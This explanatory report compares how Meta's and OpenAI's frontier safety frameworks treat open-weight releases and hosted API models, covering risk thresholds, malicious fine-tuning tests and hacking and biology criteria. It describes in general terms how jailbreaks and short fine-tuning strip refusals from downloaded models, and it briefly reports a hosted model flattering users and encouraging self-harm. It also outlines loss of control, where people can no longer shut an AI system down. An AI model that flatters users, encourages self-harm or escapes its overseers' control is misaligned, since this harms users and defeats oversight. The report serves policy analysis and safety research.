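# How frontier safety frameworks treat open-weight release and hosted API deployment

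## What the frameworks decide, and what changes when weights are published

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The developer names abilities it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards, or to holding a model back, once a model has them. Many of the usual safeguards work only because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers also publish models as files that anyone can download, which removes most of that control. The frameworks of Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in how they treat downloadable models.

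### Weights and ways of giving access

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and the model uses them to turn an input into an output. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying that development cost and without the developer's knowledge.

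In hosted deployment, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers. Customers send requests through an app, or from their own software through an API, and receive only the answers. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training code and data, and some, including Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences, although people often call these models "open source".

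Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private. Publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model's internals, small firms adapt it to a neglected language or specialised trade, and hospitals run it without sending patient data to anyone. But dangerous capabilities reach open models after only a short delay. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

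Several arrangements fall between hosted API access and open-weight release. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes how a model behaves, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers. The American start-up Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places the risk of this arrangement between that of an ordinary API and that of a download, because customers can push the model further towards harmful uses but the host can still watch them, keep its guardrails in place and cut them off. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safety training.

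A developer can also give a few vetted researchers or security firms access to a model's internals, including its weights. If the developer sends them copies, it depends on each recipient's care and computer security.

One model can be released through several of these channels at once. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Thinking Machines put the full weights of Inkling on Hugging Face and offered the same model for fine-tuning on Tinker. A customer banned from Tinker can download Inkling instead, so the most open channel determines the level of risk. A developer can also start with a hosted model and publish the weights later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published.

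### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt one, a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind announced its policy on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and hoped to have it in full operation by early 2025.

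Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.AI. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to deploying a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards stays below them. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

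These commitments contain no separate condition for publishing weights. They mention weights only when they address securing "unreleased" ones. A published model falls under the general rule on remaining risk, and companies must consider the setting in which they deploy a model and how well its safeguards work there. The commitments leave each signatory to decide how to do that for a downloadable model. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) links it to the company's promise in Seoul. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Companies keep revising their frameworks, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

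### From threat model to decision

The frameworks differ in vocabulary and detail but mostly follow the same sequence. They start with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. In a common one, a person with some scientific training wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the practical know-how. The developer then uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the AI model would supply the missing know-how. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, set one threshold at a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

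Next the developer tests the model. It may ask the model questions written by specialists, compare novices who have the model with novices who do not, or hire a red team to act as attackers. A model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is, so OpenAI planned from the start to test versions that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Google DeepMind added early-warning tests, which are meant to show that a model is approaching the threshold before it gets there. The results are often unclear. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had reached a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

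Those safeguards include weight security, which keeps outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing or altering the weights, and deployment safeguards, which limit what people can do with the model in use. Once both are in place, the developer estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, the company would run the same evaluations before and after adding safeguards, and could deploy the model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or lower. Executives or a committee then decide whether to deploy the model, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain conditions for stopping a deployment.

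### Which safeguards the developer still controls

Publishing the weights matters at the residual-risk step, because that step depends on what the safeguards will do once other people have the model. For example, Anthropic (2026), the company's public log of changes to its policy, describes four layers of safeguards that it planned for hosted models in October 2024. Access controls determine who gets which version of the model. Classifiers, which are smaller models that detect dangerous content, screen prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring examines the traffic in more depth afterwards, and a response team deals with new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. All four layers operate on the company's side of the connection and are not part of the weights.

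Two other safeguards remain in the model when its weights are published, although the developer has no control over them after release. The developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are imperfect even on a hosted model, and in one public exercise people collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading systems. Someone who has the weights can often remove the refusals altogether with a fairly short round of fine-tuning.

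A developer can publish input and output filters alongside a model, but users who run their own copy can leave them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters to guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and to help companies that want to build a safe product on the model.

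A developer can check identities, monitor use and ban accounts only while people use the model through its service, which they no longer need to do once they have downloaded the weights. Some of these powers pass to other companies. Hugging Face can ask for identification or take a model down, and a cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers. The developer's licence may still forbid weapons work, but the developer cannot see who is breaking the terms. Tse and colleagues add that people who upload modified copies do not reliably keep the use restrictions.

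The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published with open weights in August 2025. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month. OpenAI could take down its own copy or offer a better model, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

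Weight security, finally, loses its purpose for the model in question. Nobody needs to steal a file that is free to download.

### One limit on residual risk, two results

An invented example shows how these losses can reverse a decision. Suppose a developer expects 200 people a year to ask its new model for serious help with an attack. Without safeguards, one in ten of them would succeed because of the model, which means 20 successful attacks a year. The developer's limit on residual risk is two a year.

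On the developer's own servers, refusals, filters and bans together stop 95 per cent of those successes:

200 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.95) = 1

The result is under the limit, and the developer can offer the model as a hosted service. If it publishes the weights, the filters and bans drop out. Refusal training still stops people who cannot remove it themselves and do not find a copy from which somebody else has removed it. Suppose that is 20 per cent:

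200 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 16

That is eight times the limit, so the developer cannot publish. The model's abilities, the attackers and the limit are the same in both cases.

Solving the same calculation for capability gives the most capable model that could be released through each channel within the limit. A hosted model could make the difference for up to one attacker in five, and a downloadable model for up to one in eighty. Tse and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

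The 20 per cent is the least certain number here, and it could easily be too high. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users need no skill once a professional team has stripped the safeguards from a model and posted the result. The 95 per cent is uncertain as well. If a new jailbreak cut it to 60 per cent, the hosted model would produce 8 successes a year and exceed the limit, but the developer could patch the filter or suspend the service. If the model were downloadable, the developer would have to hope that hosting sites and potential victims improved their defences.

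The example also assumes that the attackers can't get comparable help elsewhere. If 15 of the 16 could have succeeded with another model already free to download, publication adds only one success a year. This increase is the marginal risk, and a developer that applies its limit to marginal risk could publish after all.

Real frameworks do not give figures like these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, they typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it examined below 25 per cent for how well they define the risk they will tolerate, since many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The two channels must still be compared, but in less precise terms.

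### Three ways to treat publication

A framework can handle the difference with separate written criteria that apply only when the developer publishes weights. These might include a lower capability threshold, such as the one in eighty above. They might also include an extra test such as malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to be as harmful as possible before release to estimate the worst case. Tse and colleagues propose criteria of this sort, reserving full release for models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after hostile modification and recommending staged or restricted access for models in the next higher risk group. The developer has to commit to such criteria in advance, when nobody measures these risks well.

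Another approach is to treat the release of weights as deployment without safeguards. The developer keeps one set of thresholds and one procedure, but gives no credit for any protection that outsiders can remove. Most of the argument is then about which safeguards deserve credit. For the invented model, all 20 successes count under a strict reading, and 16 count under a milder one that gives refusal training some credit. Both totals are over the limit. A model that is harmless without safeguards can be released freely, but one that needs them to be acceptable has to stay on the developer's servers until someone invents safeguards that outsiders can't remove.

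The remaining approach is discretion, where executives or a committee decide each case, perhaps with a list of things to consider, such as the value of open research or the models that competitors have already published. They could release the invented model despite the 16 because they expected the benefits to be larger, or refuse to release a much safer one. A framework that does not mention publication has much the same effect, since whoever runs the company then decides.

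Policies can mix these approaches, for instance by requiring an extra test and then letting a committee decide how to interpret the result. A practical way to tell the approaches apart is to ask whether an outsider with the test results and the framework's text could predict the decision.

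## Meta: the same risk thresholds, with harder tests for open release

Of the four companies, Meta has the longest record of publishing the weights of its main models. Its framework applies the same risk limit to models it publishes and models it hosts, but when Meta wants to publish a model, it assumes a more capable attacker and tests the model harder. If the model is still weak under this testing, an outsider with the results could predict that Meta is free to publish it. The decision about a dangerous model is harder to predict, because the framework does not specify which safeguards count once outsiders have the weights.

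### Two versions of one framework

Meta's first policy, the Frontier AI Framework, is dated 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The change log in its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates version 2 to 7 April 2026. Meta announced the new version a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on a new model called Muse Spark.

In both versions, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, works out threat scenarios that could lead to each one, and identifies the abilities a model would need for the scenario to succeed. One outcome is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group of such people manages complex laboratory work. The abilities that would help them include graduate-level science and explaining technical material to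 a non-expert. An outcome has to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about with existing tools. The 2025 version covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and version 2 adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system.

Meta then gives the model one of three ratings. In the table, "uplift" means the extra help a person gets from the model beyond what existing resources provide.

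| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Continue only with validated safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
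| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

"Uniquely enable" was the weakest phrase in the 2025 text. Meta defined a critical model as one without which the scenario would not occur. If two companies each had a model that could talk a novice through the missing steps of a weapons project, neither model would count as critical, because the novice could use the other. Version 2 relies mainly on "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. The change log presents this as the new main standard for both high and critical ratings. For high ratings, the change is smaller than it seems, because the 2025 version already used "significant uplift", and it is not obvious which of those two phrases is stricter.

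The 2025 version also let Meta lower a critical rating by revising the framework. If a model could carry out a threat scenario but another barrier still prevented catastrophe, Meta would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and rate the model again, possibly as only high. Version 2 no longer contains this procedure.

At the high risk level, the change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it looks, because under the 2025 table Meta already had to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, and could presumably release it after that. The new wording suits hosted models, because filters, monitoring and user bans can do much to reduce the risk. A flat ban on release was arguably the better rule for downloadable models, since so few safeguards remain for them.

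*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had criticised developers for not defining how much risk they will tolerate, and Meta's 2025 text was clearly open to that criticism. In a footnote, Meta wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive figures for uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. Version 2 has figures for hacking, biology and loss of control, although Meta offers many of them as examples that it may revise.

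### Five kinds of deployment and two decision-makers

The 2025 framework distinguished closed deployment, limited release to trusted partners and full release. Version 2 has five categories. In an internal deployment, only Meta's staff use the model. A limited deployment gives the final version to a few vetted outsiders, and a controlled deployment gives a model to a small percentage of a product's users before everyone else, as in an A/B test. In a closed release, Meta puts the model into its products for the general public but keeps the weights. In an open release, Meta publishes the weights. Meta's definition of a closed release does not mention paid API access, but its testing rules group the two together.

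At the start of an assessment, Meta records the planned deployment and the abilities it expects the model to have, and chooses its tests accordingly. Staff usually test a version without safeguards first and base the rating on the results. Once safeguards are in place, the research or product team reviews the estimate of residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed.

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" made the decision. Version 2 assigns it to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who can approve the model or ask for more tests or safeguards. One passage allows either of them to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The inconsistency may not matter much, since the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework gives nobody outside the company a veto.

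Meta also takes a model's benefits into account, and admits that this involves subjective judgement. The thresholds still apply however useful the model is, so a model with a high risk rating must come down to moderate before Meta deploys it.

### How the tests differ for open release

Version 2 treats open release differently in three places. The most important is the attacker Meta assumes when it checks its safeguards. For a closed deployment, Meta assumes someone with API access who uses the best available jailbreaks. For published weights, it assumes someone who can also train the model further and change how it behaves.

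Meta also tries to find out how much such a person could achieve. Its tests of any model may include a version that no longer refuses requests. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate an upper bound on its abilities. This is malicious fine-tuning, which Meta calls "domain-specific capability training".

The remaining difference is in disclosure. Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier model release, closed or open, with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. If a hosted model later becomes downloadable, Meta must update the report "promptly", but it can publish the weights first.

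Meta applies the same assumption about attackers and the same extra training to a hosted model if customers can fine-tune it through an API. Its testing therefore depends on whether outsiders can retrain a model or only prompt it. The host of a fine-tuning API still has more ways to reduce the risk afterwards than a developer that has published the weights.

The 2025 framework covered this in much less detail. Meta said it would consider the planned release and the tools an attacker might add to the model, but did not describe an attacker who retrains it. Its examples of safeguards included misuse filters, sanctions screening and blocking users by location, all of which depend on controlling access.

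There is a good case for keeping the thresholds the same. An attack does the same harm whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one, so a company should tolerate the same amount of risk from either. The two channels differ in how much capability attackers can get out of the model and what obstacles they face, and a developer can try to measure both. Meta's method works like the invented example of the 200 would-be attackers, where a single limit allowed the hosted model and ruled out the download. Meta also doesn't have to guess how much lower a special threshold for open models should be. Fine-tuning raises the score that Meta compares with the limit, so open models cross the limit at a lower level of ability, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

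Meta also argues that publishing weights lets outside researchers examine the model and check Meta's assessment much better than they could through an API. This helps with the next model, but the check comes too late for the one already released.

The method's weakness is that it relies heavily on the measurements. Version 2 sets no minimum for the computing power, data or staff time used in the capability training. If Meta's team trains the model for a week with mediocre data, its "upper bound" will be lower than what a determined group could reach a year later with better methods. Once a model reaches an operational threshold, the framework also requires safeguards throughout its life, and Meta cannot meet that requirement for copies on other people's computers.

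### One model, two ratings for hacking

Meta's method is clearest in its rules on hacking. Meta begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge has one target with few defences, and the model gets no hints. Meta measures pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts.

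If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category of challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. A score of 75 per cent or more in any category makes it provisionally high, and Meta will not go ahead with the deployment until it has run harder tests. The deployment determines what Meta measures:

- For internal use, Meta tests the base model.
- For an app or an ordinary API, it adds tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and act in several steps.
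- For published weights or a fine-tuning API, it does all of this and also fine-tunes the model.

A hypothetical model might score 60 per cent with tools in its best category, and 80 per cent after Meta fine-tunes it. It would count as moderate risk or lower as an ordinary API service, so Meta could deploy it that way. It would be provisionally high risk as a download or as a hosted service with fine-tuning, and Meta could not release the weights for now.

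Ten attempts make the test more sensitive than the percentages suggest. If every challenge were equally hard and the model succeeded with probability p at each attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A score of 60 per cent corresponds to success in about 9 per cent of single attempts, 75 per cent to about 13 per cent, and 80 per cent to about 15 per cent. A model can therefore fail more than five out of six single attempts and still trigger the harder tests. The exact figures change because real challenges vary in difficulty. Allowing repeated attempts is a fair way to represent an attacker who can easily keep trying, but it also means that a fairly small gain from fine-tuning can change the rating.

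Meta then bases the rating on the harder tests. In one, the model has to break into a simulated corporate network, move between several machines and reach its objective without setting off standard alarms. In another, it has to find a critical flaw in widely used software and write working code to exploit it. If the fine-tuned model fails at such tasks, Meta can lower the rating to moderate and publish the model. Success at even one network challenge within ten attempts would be enough for a high rating.

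The system-level safeguards Meta names for hacking are classifiers, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity checks and logging, all of which work only on a hosted model. Meta would also study whether the ability helps defenders more than attackers, and could give the model to software companies and open-source projects first. But if the downloadable model is rated high, Meta has almost no way to bring the rating back to moderate except refusal training, and the framework assumes that an attacker can retrain the model.

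### Can the biology criteria work for a download?

For biological weapons, version 2 gives an example of how much refusal would be enough on BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that contains requests for information that could help somebody develop a weapon. A model rated above moderate should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each attack in a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta may demand more if the model's abilities or the deployment make it riskier.

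These are low bars even for a hosted model. Up to one dangerous request in five could get through without a jailbreak, and up to three in five with one. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 40 per cent refusal rate would have a 1 per cent chance of five refusals in a row (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). In practice they are not independent, because a model may consistently refuse one topic and answer another. An answer that gets through can also be wrong or useless. Five suspicious requests could lead to a ban if the model runs on Meta's servers, but they have no consequences if it runs on the attacker's own computer.

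Meta does not settle which attacks belong in the "portfolio", so it is unclear how the criteria apply to an open model. If the portfolio contains only jailbreak prompts, a downloadable model could pass with good refusal training. That would be a poor measure of the danger, because a person with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. If the portfolio includes retraining, the model must still refuse or answer safely 40 per cent of the time after being trained to comply. Such retraining often removes refusals, so a model with a high rating would probably fail and stay on Meta's servers.

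Including retraining fits the rest of version 2 better, because Meta assumes elsewhere that an open model's attackers can retrain it. It would also bring Meta close to treating open release as deployment without safeguards, at least in biology. Demanding a higher score before retraining instead, perhaps 95 per cent rather than 80, wouldn't help much if the refusals don't survive retraining. Meta would do better to make the model less capable, for instance by removing hazardous material from the training data. If the model then stayed at moderate risk after capability training, it would not need to meet the refusal criteria.

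Loss of control poses a similar problem. Meta's plans for this risk rely heavily on systems that detect bad behaviour before and during deployment, and on keeping models easy to monitor. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment. But if it publishes the weights, each person who runs the model becomes responsible for monitoring it, and many of them won't do it.

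### Models outside the definition

These rules apply only to what Meta calls "Frontier AI", and the definition has changed. The introduction to the 2025 framework covered future models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the glossary covered only models that exceed them. The glossary's definition allowed Meta to publish a powerful model without applying the framework if another developer had a better one. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote that Meta was falling behind the leading laboratories and had lost its lead in open-weight models to China's DeepSeek. A company in that position could have released models for years without the framework applying to any of them.

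Version 2 closes much of this gap. A general-purpose model now counts if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or if its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

The last condition will rarely catch a small model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 30 billion parameters would therefore reach the limit only after

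10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 560 trillion tokens

This is far more text than developers normally use for a model of that size. As training methods improve, the same limit applies to even fewer of the models with a given level of ability. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

A small model must therefore usually qualify through its abilities. This part of the definition is partly circular, because Meta has to predict how capable the model is likely to be before it knows whether the framework applies. Fine-tuning might make an unremarkable small model dangerous, but the framework requires testing for this only in models that already count as frontier models. Specialised tools, such as a model that only designs proteins, also fall outside the definition because they are not general-purpose.

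Meta tests more widely than the definition requires. The model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a small model with downloadable weights, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The chemical and biological rating is moderate or lower.

### From Llama to the closed Muse models

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023, before it had a safety framework, and outside developers could download and adapt the models. According to Fortune, the models gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while its rivals earned more by selling access to theirs.

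Meta relied on research papers and model cards to report the risks of these models. The 2025 framework referred readers to the Llama papers for details of safeguards, and Meta had also published CyberSecEval, its own test of hacking ability. But Meta did not commit to publishing which of the three ratings a model received, or why, until version 2 introduced preparedness reports. Under the 2025 framework, the public would therefore have had little means of checking a Llama release against the thresholds, even if the model fell within the definition.

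In February 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. But in a July memo quoted by Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Version 2 no longer includes the intention to continue open releases, and lists published weights only as something Meta may share if its procedures allow it.

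Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, and safety is a plausible reason. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the model's chemical and biological abilities were probably at the high level before safeguards. With safeguards, Meta judged the residual risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. Fortune reported that the model refused 98 per cent of requests on a bioweapons benchmark, which is impressive for a hosted assistant but does not show how the model would behave after retraining. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covered a version that sets several agents to work on one problem. Meta could not rule out a high rating for that version without safeguards either, and it rated the remaining risk only for a chat interface. To publish either model under version 2, Meta would have had to show that its safeguards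 held against people who could retrain it.

The commercial reasons were at least as strong. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that the "disastrous" release of Llama 4 led Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's whole AI organisation. They put Meta's investment in the data company Scale AI, which brought its chief executive Alexandr Wang to Meta, at 14.3 billion dollars. After spending this much, Meta had reason to want models that competitors could not download. *Life After Llama* explains the change almost entirely in terms of products. Meta was developing the abilities its own apps needed, and a private preview of an API put it in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

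It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. The framework requires Meta to justify deploying a model but not keeping its weights private, so even a sound safety report may not explain why a model stayed closed. The memo shows that Zuckerberg was considering safety nine months before the launch, but Meta's next steps suggest that commercial considerations mattered more.

### Open weights again in 2026

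On 10 August 2026 Meta released a new open-weight model and said more would follow soon. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also called for lower American barriers to open models to help them compete with Chinese ones. On the same day ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) connected the release with an essay by Zuckerberg. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he describes a balance of power as the foundation of safety and objects to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe.

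This argument does not fit easily with Meta's framework. If spreading powerful AI widely makes the world safer, then publishing weights reduces risk, and a company might accept some extra danger from misuse in return. Version 2 does not allow this trade-off at the high risk level, where Meta must first reduce the risk of catastrophe to moderate. Wide access may well protect people against an overbearing government or company, but it is less clear how it would protect them against a small group with a biological weapon, since giving everybody else the same model does not stop an outbreak.

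A much larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which are used at a time. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The licence restricts some commercial use, but many developers can use the model for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to the model Meta had kept closed in April.

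Meta says that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It calls the governing policy the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so version 2 may already have been replaced, or at least renamed.

The release is the hardest test so far of Meta's approach because three months earlier, in July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) placed the previous version at the high level before safeguards, although not for loss of control. Several layers of safeguards then brought the residual risk down to moderate or lower. If version 1.2 was about as capable, Meta could have met its threshold for open release in one of two ways. It could have reduced the dangerous abilities, so that the open model stayed at moderate even after capability training. Or it could have left the abilities in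 place and counted the extra safety training as lowering the risk, in which case the decision depends on how well that training withstands attempts to undo it.

Meta does not explain in its announcement which of these happened. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. The emphasis on safety training suggests that refusals account for at least part of the result. To assess the decision, an outsider would need the score after capability training, the refusal rate after hostile fine-tuning, and how much effort Meta put into each kind of training.

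Meta also wants people to retrain the model. PyTorch, a software toolkit many developers use to build AI models, supported both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Muse Spark Open from the first day. When Meta assesses a threat, it may count lack of computing power as a barrier to misuse, but anyone who can buy two high-end Apple desktop computers can run this model. Retraining it takes more hardware, which an attacker could rent.

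On the day of the release, Meta described the full evaluation report as "available soon". People had already downloaded the weights by the time Meta published the report.

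## OpenAI: one set of thresholds for hosted and open models

OpenAI keeps its most capable models on its own servers, and it wrote its framework mainly for those models. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no separate threshold for open-weight release and doesn't state when OpenAI may release a model's weights. But its requirements for a dangerous model are very hard to meet once anyone can download the weights. They come close to banning open release for models that are dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI could arguably release the weights of a model it rates as dangerous in AI self-improvement.

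### What High and Critical require

Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025. It covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat without precedent. OpenAI tracks three categories:

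| Category | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | High-standard security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
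| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
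| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

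In biology, OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 would. If a newer open model offered the same help, the rating would therefore not go down. However, a separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the evidence. It receives one report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has reached a threshold, another on the safeguards. It then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. Different conditions could mean keeping a model hosted when a team had wanted to publish its weights. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, with or without the group. The board can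 reverse that decision.

### The three mentions of published weights

OpenAI refers to releasing weights three times in version 2, once in connection with the framework's scope. OpenAI does not define "deployment", but it uses the word for internal use as well as for products, and it lists releasing weights among the changes in a model's deployment that can require a new assessment. Suppose OpenAI has offered a model through its API for a year, relying on filters and account bans, and now wants to publish the weights. The old safeguards report no longer describes the deployment, so the process has to start again.

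This rule requires a new assessment only if the change makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable" and the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. A footnote also exempts most smaller or compressed versions of a model that OpenAI has already found to be below High, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Developers often publish such versions, and if OpenAI had tested the original only as a hosted model, it would not necessarily know how dangerous the smaller version could become after retraining. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases.

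When OpenAI tests a model, it tries to measure everything that the attacker in its threat model could get the model to do. It uses the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. The tests should also match the access that attackers will have, and OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model if it plans to release the weights. This is the basis for the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. A model can therefore be below High as a hosted service but reach High as a download, although the definition of High is the same for both.

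The remaining mention is in an appendix of possible safeguards, where OpenAI lists "releasing weights", along with rate limits and access to fine-tuning, as something it could vary between users according to how much it trusts them. For example, it might let a government laboratory run a model on its own computers while everyone else used the API. Giving weights to one vetted recipient is very different from an open-weight release, and the appendix does not support treating the general public as trusted.

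### Does this add up to a ban?

Nowhere does OpenAI write that it will not publish a High model. A reader can derive the rule in five steps:

1. Publishing a model's weights is a form of external deployment.
2. A High model needs High-standard security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs High-standard safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
3. After publication, OpenAI controls neither who has the weights nor what people do with them.
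4. Without that control, the security measures have nothing left to protect, and the surviving safeguards against misuse are too weak.
5. OpenAI therefore cannot publish a High model.

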